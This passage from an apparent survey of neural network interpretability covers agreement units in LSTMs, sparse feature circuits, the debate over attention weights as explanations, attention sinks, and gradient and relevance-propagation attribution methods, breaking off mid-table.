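Some researchers suspected that simple rules explained most of these successes. In every sentence template that Lakretz and colleagues used when they removed units, the subject is the first noun. A network that stored whether the first noun was singular or plural until the verb came would choose the right verb form every time, and it too would need units like 776 and 988.

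Their reply rests on unit 1150. Its activity stayed high past the verb of a relative clause and dropped only after the main verb, so it didn't simply reset at the next verb. It behaved this way in several constructions, including one with two extra nouns and two extra verbs. They concluded that shallow cues cannot entirely explain agreement in LSTMs. This claim is modest and fair, and it allows for the ten units that track the latest noun, which is a shallow cue.

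Errors in other constructions are also evidence against a first-noun rule, though they hardly support the view that the networks learned grammar. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) reports that two recurrent networks did poorly when a relative clause with its own subject came before the main verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". A first-noun rule would correctly give "does", but the networks often made the verb agree with the subject of the relative clause. *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models* (2019) found that when two nouns were joined as the subject, the preference for a plural verb looked like a weighted sum of the nouns' numbers, with the later noun counting for more, which is not a rule of English grammar. Adding units did not solve the problem. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and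 humans* (2018), going from 50 units to 1,000 lowered the error rate in the hardest condition only from 30 to 24 per cent.

The dispute has carried over to transformers. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) argues that their uneven errors may point to specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) takes the idea of meaningless sentences further by replacing the subject with an invented noun, "wug" or "wugs", followed by one or more attractors, so the model can't have learnt which verbs go with it. Errors at attractors are ambiguous evidence because people make them too, and *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) finds that transformers reliably predict the human pattern when a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. The most plausible reading is that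 networks combine a structural mechanism with cruder ones that sometimes override it.

### Sparse feature circuits

Transformers have no forget gates, so researchers had to look again for the mechanism behind agreement. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, intervened on units in several models and found that the models used two distinct mechanisms, depending on the sentence's structure. Larger models did not always prefer the correct verb more strongly than smaller ones.

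In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted the same data but studied the features of sparse autoencoders instead of units. In Pythia-70M, a transformer with 70 million weights, they looked for the small set of features, and the links between them, that produces agreement, which they call a circuit.

They started from pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the model's preference for a plural verb:

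m = log P(are) − log P(is)

The effect of a feature is the change in m when the model processes "The teacher" but the feature takes the value it has in "The teachers". Running the model again for each of many thousands of features would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from slopes:

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the feature) × (new value − old value)

For example, if a feature goes from 0 to 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of the feature (the slope), the estimated effect is 0.6. A single calculation backwards through the model gives the slopes for all the features. A slope can change as the feature's value changes, so the researchers averaged it over ten steps between the old value and the new one. They kept the features with large effects and used a similar method to estimate the links between them.

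To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Fewer than 100 features and other nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 units to account for half. Removing only a few nodes destroyed the model's performance.

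Some of those nodes, however, are the parts of vectors that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, rather than features. When Marks and colleagues left out the remainders for the model's central vector, the circuits performed much worse. So part of the computation depends on these remainders, which nobody has interpreted.

For agreement across a relative clause, they examined a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the number to the end of that clause or phrase, where the model has to choose the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases was largely the same. This mechanism partly resembles the LSTM's store and protecting signal. However, the 86-node circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth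 of the model's preference for the matching verb.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) returned to Pythia-70M and found that most of its number features respond to plural subjects. The model favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject produces a plural verb mainly by suppressing that default. If the verb directly follows its subject, the model does not need attention to make the two agree. At longer distances, number information can go straight from the subject to the last word, or pass through competing singular and plural features.

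An LSTM seems to have had the same default. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) describes a 2019 study in which an LSTM showed a strong bias towards singular verbs. Lakretz's group had suggested the opposite, that a network which loses track of the subject would fall back on plural verb forms because they are more frequent in English.

### Back to single units

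In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the gap between 100 nodes and 1,500 units to where earlier researchers had measured the units. The gap had seemed to confirm that units are the wrong thing to study. A feed-forward layer computes a set of activations, passes each one separately through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them with a matrix of weights. Earlier comparisons used the numbers after the mixing, where there is little reason for one number to have a meaning of its own.

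Measuring units before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap between units and autoencoder features. On the agreement data from Marks and colleagues, about 200 feed-forward units reproduced Llama 3.1's preferences between verb forms almost perfectly. The evaluation used only 40 pairs of sentences for each structure, but tests on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion. At least for agreement, finding a small circuit may not require an autoencoder, though autoencoder features may still be easier to interpret. People in the 2024 study rated features as much more interpretable than units, but that study measured the units after the mixing.

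*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement to even fewer components. In Pythia-1b, 18 feed-forward units and one attention head carry most of the information about the subject's number to the verb. The researchers required that replacing the components' values with averages weaken the preference for the right verb, and that copying in their values from the sentence whose subject had the other number push the preference towards the other verb. Within the attention head, the information travels along a single direction. The same components also worked for relative clauses and for natural sentences from Wikipedia.

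They also followed the circuit through training. Early on, the model chose the singular verb whatever the subject was. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural sentence in 99.0 per cent of pairs. The mechanism went on changing long after that. Two attention heads carried the subject's number early in training, but a different head did so at the end, and many of the same units switched from one route to another. The number of units needed to account for half the effect fell unevenly. It was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

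This reorganisation did not make the model better at the task. Its accuracy had fallen to 94.8 per cent by the end of training, and the sentences it got wrong were ones with an attractor.

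## Attention weights in translation and classification

To find the units and features behind subject-verb agreement, researchers had to alter internal values one at a time and check whether the model's choice of verb changed. Attention weights seemed to require no such experiments, because researchers could simply print them.

### Heat maps

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a heat map, with a row for each French word the network wrote, a column for each English source word, and lighter cells for larger weights. Most of the light cells lay along the diagonal, because English and French largely share their word order. The light cells left the diagonal where the order differed, as in "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne" in French. When the network wrote "zone", it skipped two words and put its weight on "Area", then moved back one word at a time.

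In another sentence, the network translated "the man" as "l'homme" and divided the weight for "l'" between "the" and "man". This makes sense because "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", and the choice depends on the next word.

Older translation systems relied on word alignments, which are lists of links between source words and translated words. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, says that an alignment can serve as an explanation of a translation, and calls it "tempting" to read attention in the same way. Attention seemed to provide this explanation without extra work. Bahdanau's network learned from pairs of sentences alone, without being given any alignments, and its attention weights, unlike a probe, are part of the network's own calculation.

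Bahdanau and colleagues published attention maps for four sentences, too few to show how often attention picks out the right word. They drew three of the four at random, which guards against showing only the best cases, but the pool was limited to sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words.

### Attention compared with word alignment

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with word alignments in translation networks from the University of Edinburgh. They used fast-align, a conventional alignment program, to link words in each source sentence to words in its translation. They then measured how often the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align had linked to the translated word, and how much of the total attention weight fell on linked words.

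| Translation | Most attended word matches (%) | Weight on linked words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| English to German | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| Czech to English | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| English to Czech | 76.1 | 59.7 |
| Russian to English | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| English to Russian | 73.4 | 64.1 |

In five of the six networks, attention agreed with fast-align about three quarters of the time. Fast-align also makes mistakes, so its errors may account for some of the disagreements. The German-to-English network was the exception. In the example Koehn and Knowles print, all the weights seem to be off by one position, so a reader of the heat map would link nearly every English word to the wrong German one. Yet the network translated well. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data.

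Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, also studied German-to-English translation, but compared attention with human alignments of 508 sentences. They tested two designs. The one that fed the result of each attention step into the next translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9, and its attention was closer to the human alignments. When they took the most attended word as the aligned one, its alignment error rate was 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the other design and 0.31 for GIZA++, a conventional alignment program. So translating German into English does not always produce the shift by one position.

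Agreement also depended on the part of speech. When the network wrote a noun, 68 per cent of the attention weight fell on the aligned source words, compared with 49 per cent for verbs. Numbers had the highest share (73 per cent) and particles such as "off" and "up" the lowest (36 per cent). The share over all words was 54 per cent.

The network predicted verbs better than nouns even though it put more weight away from the aligned word for verbs, which suggests that this weight was not simply an error. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs and negation (16 per cent), auxiliary verbs (9), subjects (9) and objects (9), all of which can help in choosing a verb and its form. Ghader and Monz concluded that attention gathers useful context as well as the word to translate, and that forcing it to follow alignments might make verb translation worse.

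This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not remove the extra weight to see whether verb translation got worse. Verbs might also be easier to predict from the English words already written. Punctuation received 16 per cent of the remaining weight for nouns and 28 per cent for conjunctions. A comma may help to place a conjunction, but it is hard to see how it would help choose a noun.

### Why weight on a position is not weight on a word

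The decoder averages hidden states rather than words, and each state also reflects the surrounding words. A heat map doesn't show this because its columns are labeled only with the word at each position.

Suppose an encoder processes "das Haus ist klein" ("the house is small"), and each of its states consists of 20 per cent of the current word's vector and 80 per cent of the previous one's. To write "house", the decoder puts a weight of 0.9 on the state at "ist" and 0.1 on the state at "Haus". The share of each word in the resulting average is:

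Haus: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

ist: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

das: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The heat map shows 90 per cent of the weight on "ist", but about three quarters of the information comes from "Haus", and the translation is right. Training rewards only good translations, so an encoder can store information about a word one position away from where the word occurs. This may have happened in the German-to-English network. Koehn and Knowles did not test it, but a researcher could replace one German word at a time and record which position's state changes most.

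The same mixing might explain some of the attention weight on punctuation, because the state at a comma can hold information about the words around it. Tigges and colleagues later found this for sentiment.

### Heads in the transformer

The transformer relies far more on attention than earlier models did, so its attention weights seemed even more promising as a way to look inside the model. Each layer of the 2017 model has eight attention heads with separate weight matrices, so one head can focus on a neighbouring word while another focuses on a distant one.

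Vaswani and colleagues drew attention weights as lines between words, with a colour for each head and darker lines for larger weights. In the fifth of the encoder's six layers, many heads linked "making" to the distant words that complete its phrase, "more difficult". Two heads had sharply focused weights at "its", and the researchers described them as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. They offered the drawings as evidence that heads learn different tasks, many of them related to grammar and meaning, and that attention could make models more interpretable as a "side benefit". The drawings show that heads differ, but they come from a handful of chosen examples. The researchers did not count how often a head behaved this way, or disable one to measure the effect on translation.

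*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) examined a translation model that received a context sentence along with the sentence to be translated. When people marked the noun phrase that "it" referred to, the model's attention picked out the same one 72 per cent of the time. For "you", attention agreed with an automatic tool in 67 per cent of cases, while always choosing the first noun agreed in 63 per cent. Attention in this model therefore corresponds to what pronouns refer to, though for some pronouns a crude rule does nearly as well.

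*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) describes heads in GPT-2 that focus on items in a list, on verbs or on acronyms, and others that link opening and closing punctuation or a subject and its verb.

A transformer has many layers and heads, so it is less clear which attention weights to compare with an alignment. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, found that the obvious ways of reading a transformer's attention gave poor alignments. They added an attention layer that could draw only on the encoder. For each word of a given translation, they then adjusted this layer's attention weights to make the word as probable as possible. The resulting alignments were about as good as those of GIZA++, although the model does not use the adjusted weights when it produces a translation.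 The model's states therefore contained the information about which word translates which, even though its ordinary attention weights did not show it.

### Different weights, same prediction

By 2019 researchers had turned to debating attention weights in classification, where people more often want to know the reasons for a decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested LSTMs that processed a text in both directions and classified it from an average of the hidden states, weighted by attention. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

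Their two other measures were a gradient score, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges in the table cover the two classes in each task.

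| Task | LSTM, gradients | Word-by-word encoder, gradients | LSTM, deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Stanford sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment, IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes, from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. Noise could explain part of the disagreement, since a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary. But it should also reduce the agreement between the gradient and deletion rankings, and in most tasks those two agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention weights might still be accurate for the few most important words.

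Attention agreed with the gradients far better in the third column's model, where each state depends only on its own word. This suggests that agreement was weaker in the LSTM mainly because its states mix information from different words.

Next, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one film review, the model put most weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was favourable. Shuffling the weights of this review typically changed the output by 0.006. With the weight on "was" instead, the output was still 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words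 in these records are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

A little arithmetic shows how the prediction can stay the same. The output layer multiplies the averaged state by a vector θ, so the output is

σ(Σⱼ aⱼ(θ · hⱼ))

Each position therefore contributes a single number, θ · hⱼ, in proportion to its weight. Suppose an LSTM has carried the review's negative sentiment into every hidden state, so that the numbers for "what a waste" are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any weights that add to 1 give an average between −4.7 and −4.5, so the output is about 0.01 whatever the heat map looks like. If each state instead reflects only its own word, the numbers might be 0, 0 and −6. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the output is 0.008, but if "what" and "waste" swap weights, it rises to 0.35.

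### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard. They asked only whether states with large weights matter to the output, leaving aside the link between states and words. They set selected weights to zero, scaled up the rest to add to 1 again, and recorded whether the classification changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings.

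Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random item, which is some evidence that attention weights indicate importance. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But in the models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the classification in 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents, even though a typical document had ten sentences or fewer.

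They then removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed. An accurate ranking should change the decision after few removals. For comparison, they also ranked the items by how strongly the decision responded to a small change in each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed neighbouring words, the texts where this gradient ranking changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

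The comparison somewhat favours gradients. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that supports the chosen rating from one that counts against it, even though removing the second kind only strengthens the decision. A gradient has a sign, so ranking by gradient puts the supporting sentences first. Serrano and Smith recognised that importance could also mean influence towards any class, which their test would miss. But people usually read a heat map as showing the reasons for the decision, and for that purpose the missing sign is a defect.

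They also varied how far the encoder mixed the words. With a recurrent encoder over the full text, they often had to remove a very large fraction of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove far fewer when the encoder could combine a word only with its two neighbours on either side, and fewer still without any encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This supports what Jain and Wallace had suspected about recurrent encoders.

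### What counts as a fair alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's altered weights. A trained component normally computes the weights from the states, but Jain and Wallace had bypassed it and chosen new weights separately for each text. They had therefore not shown that any model would produce these weights. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result.

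Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained the same LSTMs with equal weights on every position. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball-or-hockey task and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a task with news articles. They dropped both tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

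They also retrained the model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. For the Stanford sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, they differed a great deal between runs, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights.

For a fairer alternative, they trained a complete second model, an "adversary", to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently:

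loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. On all four remaining tasks, an adversary was about as accurate as the original even though its weights were far from the original's, at an average distance of 0.41 to 0.51 out of a maximum of 0.69. But when the weights had to differ by that much or more, the adversary's predictions usually differed more from the original's than the predictions in Jain and Wallace's search did. In one example, that search had moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the adversary still spread it over several.

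Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that computed them. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple classifier's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
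| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the LSTM's weights mark words that are useful for the task. It mostly did much worse with the adversary's weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the adversary's weights and the LSTM's are not equally good explanations.

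That last step is weaker than it looks. Training pushed the adversary's attention away from the words the original attended to, so if those words were useful, its weights were bound to be poor guides. Yet the adversary classified the texts about as well as the original did. Since its largest weights fell on words of little use, it must have got its information some other way, presumably through states that mix many words. An LSTM can evidently be accurate while its attention weights mislead, and it is impossible to tell from the weights alone whether this has happened.

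The rest of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides one possible explanation, and that Jain and Wallace's results do not undermine work that aims for plausibility. But they agreed that the results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. In an LSTM, attention weights are fair evidence of which words tend to matter for a task, but poor evidence of which words decided a particular case.

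*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful scores for the input words should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance. They concluded that even in these tasks attention can't serve as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) called the debate "unlikely to be resolved soon".

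### Attention sinks

Large language models have since provided an example of attention weight that does not reflect a token's meaning. In many of their heads, most of the weight falls on the first token of the text (a token is a word or part of a word), whatever that token is. Often it is only a marker for the beginning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention on average and 83 per cent in one layer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) had already reported the pattern in GPT-2 and described it as probably "null attention".

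The usual explanation for attention to the first token is that a softmax forces each head's weights to add to 1. A head that attends to opening brackets, for example, has none to attend to in most sentences, but its weight must still go somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is convenient because, in a model that processes text from left to right, every later position can attend to it, while it has no earlier tokens from which to receive information.

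A sink can still be essential to the model. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and two ordinary words 0.15 and 0.05, and the sink's vector is close to zero. The head then adds very little to the model's calculation, and the large weight on the sink doesn't show which words influenced the output. If someone deletes the sink, the softmax scales the other weights up to 0.75 and 0.25, and the head adds five times as much. This may be why language models collapse when a program discards the first few tokens of a long text to save memory.

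Newer models called diffusion language models help to test this account because they fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of working from left to right, so the first position has no special advantage. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sink in these models moves around and often falls on a white-space token or on one that marks a missing word. Giving the model a sink token with a fixed position consistently improved its performance, which fits the idea that heads need somewhere to put unused weight.

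*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) studied Mamba, which carries a state from token to token, somewhat like a recurrent network, and has no softmax over positions. When the researchers rewrote its calculation as attention weights, the first token still dominated, especially in the last layers. Either the softmax is only part of the cause, or similar patterns in the two designs have different causes.

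Researchers also disagree about whether attention sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one account in which a sink lets a head do nothing, which limits how much information the layers mix. It also cites recent work arguing that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences the output. If that is right, deleting the first column of a heat map would remove something the model uses.

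### Testing what a head does

Sinks also complicate the labels people give to heads. A head may link subjects to verbs in the sentences someone chose to draw, but put nearly all its weight on the first token in other sentences. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as correlations useful for forming hypotheses, and says researchers should confirm each hypothesis by disabling the head.

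Researchers found the heads behind addition in GPT-J and agreement in Pythia-1b by replacing the heads' outputs. Attention weights alone would not have been enough, because they show only where a head gets its information. They don't show what the head takes from that position, which depends on a separate matrix, or whether the model uses it, which depends on later layers.

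## Tracing a sentiment prediction back to its words

Attention weights describe one step of a network's calculation. Attribution methods cover the whole calculation and estimate how much each input word contributed to the output. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) compared two such methods on an LSTM that processed sentences from film reviews in both directions and sorted them into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network classified 46.3 per cent of the Stanford test sentences correctly, and its accuracy was 82.9 per cent when it only had to separate positive from negative.

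### Scores from gradients

The gradient scores that Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights are computed from the slope of the output with respect to each number in a word's vector. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, called the size of each slope saliency. They measured it in a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM. For "I hate the movie", saliency was high at "hate" in all three networks, and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none at the other words.

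Saliency was misleading for a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain network, it was high only in the second clause. Yet the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause. Li and colleagues concluded that slopes are only a rough guide to contributions in a highly nonlinear network. For example, the tanh function turns an input of 3 into 0.995, almost its maximum, but its slope there is only 0.01. The input already has nearly all the effect it can have, so a small change to it makes hardly any difference.

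Arras and colleagues used a version of saliency that squares the slopes and adds them up over the numbers x_d in a word's vector, where f is the network's score for the chosen class:

squared gradient = Σ_d (∂f/∂x_d)²

Squaring removes the sign, so like an attention weight this score can't tell support from opposition. Another version, gradient times input, keeps the sign:

gradient times input = Σ_d x_d × ∂f/∂x_d

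### Passing the output back through the network

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 for networks without recurrence. The method passes the score f back layer by layer as "relevance" rather than using slopes in this way. At each layer, it divides the relevance among the units below so that the total stays about the same. A word's score is the relevance that reaches its vector.

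An LSTM consists mostly of weighted sums and products, so Arras and colleagues needed a rule for each. In a sum zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. In its simplest form, the rule is:

relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ × zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and the sum has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of about 6 and −2. The small number ε, here 0.001, prevents division by a number close to zero when the contributions nearly cancel. The share of relevance assigned to the constant bⱼ does not pass to the inputs, so a little relevance is lost as it moves down through the layers.

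The products are harder to handle. An LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. Suppose the gate is 0.1 and the signal is 2, so the output is 0.2. The slope of the output is 2 with respect to the gate and 0.1 with respect to the signal, so gradient times input gives each factor a score of 0.2. The two scores add up to twice the output. Arras and colleagues instead assigned the whole score to the signal and none to the gate. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared this rule with several alternatives, including a proportional rule that others had used.

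| Rule | Gate (0.1) | Signal (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All to the signal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In proportion to the two values | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Half each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last three rules all preserve the total, so conservation gives no reason to choose one over another. There would be no output without both the gate and the signal. Arras and colleagues argued that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. They also pointed out that the gate still matters indirectly, because it has already determined the size of the product. With a gate of 0.9, the output would be 1.8 and the signal would receive all of it.

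*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) gave a mathematical justification for assigning all the relevance to the signal. It compared the product with the nearest point at which it is zero. A gate computed by σ never quite reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. Only the signal changes between that point and the actual one, so it gets all the relevance. This is correct, but the result depends on the choice of comparison point. Comparing the product with its value when the gate is nearly closed would give almost all the relevance to the gate. The rule is therefore a convention, and has to be justified largely by how well the resulting scores do in tests.

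### Negation

Arras and colleagues first examined sentences with words coloured by their scores. The squared gradient gave "thrilling" and "must-see" fairly high scores as evidence for "very negative", whereas relevance propagation gave words of praise negative scores for that class. Relevance propagation also scored negations differently depending on what followed, giving "n't" a negative score for the same class before "waste" and a positive one before "worth".

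The 2019 comparison measured this by averaging scores over many short phrases. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation had an average score of 2.5 as evidence for that class, and the positive word had −1.4. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good", the three words averaged 2.74, −0.34 and −2.00. Because gates receive no relevance under this rule, a negation that worked only by closing a gate would score zero. The negations' high scores therefore suggest that the network also carries negation in its signals.

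The researchers chose these phrases by how the network had classified them, so the averages describe cases where it handled negation correctly. It often failed to do so. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the scores suggest this was because "fails" counted strongly and "never" hardly at all. New sentences supported this explanation, since the network also classified "never a must-see film" as very positive, although it handled "neither a must-see film" correctly.

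### Deleting the words with the highest scores

To test the scores on many sentences, Arras and colleagues deleted words and measured the effect on accuracy. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their vectors to zero. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they started with the words that scored highest for the right class, since deleting those should lower accuracy the most. If it had been wrong, they started with the words that scored lowest for the right class, since deleting those should raise accuracy the most.

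Relevance propagation had the largest effect in both cases. For misclassified sentences, choosing which words to delete by squared gradient did worse than choosing them at random. The squared gradient is lowest for words that hardly matter, such as "of" and "into", and deleting those can't correct an error.

The 2017 paper shows these results only as curves, but the 2019 comparison gives figures for a similar test with up to three deletions. On its scale, random deletion scores 0, and a score of 100 goes to the method that removes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the right class falls.

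| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance, in proportion | 15 | 11 |
| Relevance, half each | −3 | 3 |
| Removing each word in turn | 100 | 100 |

The results support assigning no relevance to the gate, at least in ordinary LSTMs. On sentences the network classified correctly, relevance propagation nearly matched the top-scoring method, although it needs only one forward and one backward pass instead of a separate run for every word. But the researchers acknowledged that the test favours methods that delete words, because it also measures success by deleting them.

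### Erasing words and dimensions

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had already used deletion as a method in its own right. They erased a word, or a single number in every word vector, and measured the relative rise in the loss, which is −log of the probability of the correct class:

importance = (loss after erasing − loss before) / loss before

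The word "masterpiece" was among the most important to their two-directional LSTM, with a score of 104, compared with 32 in an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network. The researchers thought that gates help an LSTM focus on words that express sentiment. The division used to calculate the scores may also explain part of the difference. When erasing a word halves the probability, the word's importance is 69 if the probability started at 0.99 but only 6.6 if it started at 0.9. A more confident network can therefore get much higher scores from the same proportional drop.

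Erasing some words improved the prediction, which made the method useful for finding errors. For example, the network had treated "shame" as criticism in a sentence praising a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it", and had done the same with "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

The experiments on single numbers show that a network can rely heavily on a number it doesn't need. The researchers trained small networks to label words with properties such as part of speech, using GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. Of the 50 numbers in each vector, number 31 was by far the most important in almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the networks, number 26 became dominant. When they removed both, the networks relied on many of the others and did no worse. Both numbers were correlated with how common a word is, and that information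 was evidently available elsewhere in the vectors.

Scores for single words can also miss words that work together. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", erasing either one may not change the classification because the other is enough. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classification. Trying every combination takes too long, so they trained a second network to choose the words. It received a reward of 1/n if removing n words changed the class and nothing otherwise.

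The researchers used hotel reviews that rated the rooms, service, value and location separately. For a network with attention, the chosen words were mostly about the right aspect. For a bidirectional LSTM, the set of chosen words was larger and sometimes included passages about something else. The researchers took this as a sign that the network with attention was better. That is plausible, and the off-topic passages may accurately show what a poor classifier relied on. The LSTM put only 29.8 per cent of the room ratings in the correct one of five classes, against 39.4 per cent for the network with attention.

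### Sentences the network was never trained on

Deleting words from a sentence often makes it ungrammatical, so a drop in accuracy may mean only that the input is strange. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan raised this objection about altered images in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They wrote that they could not think of a test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a flawed network and a flawed attribution method.

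This seems to have happened in one experiment in the 2019 comparison by Arras and colleagues. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of numbers, two of which were marked by their position in the input vector, and subtract the second marked number from the first. The correct relevance scores are known for this task. All the relevance should go to the two marked numbers, with the first number's score rising as that number increases and the second's falling as it increases.

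| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | −1 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3 |
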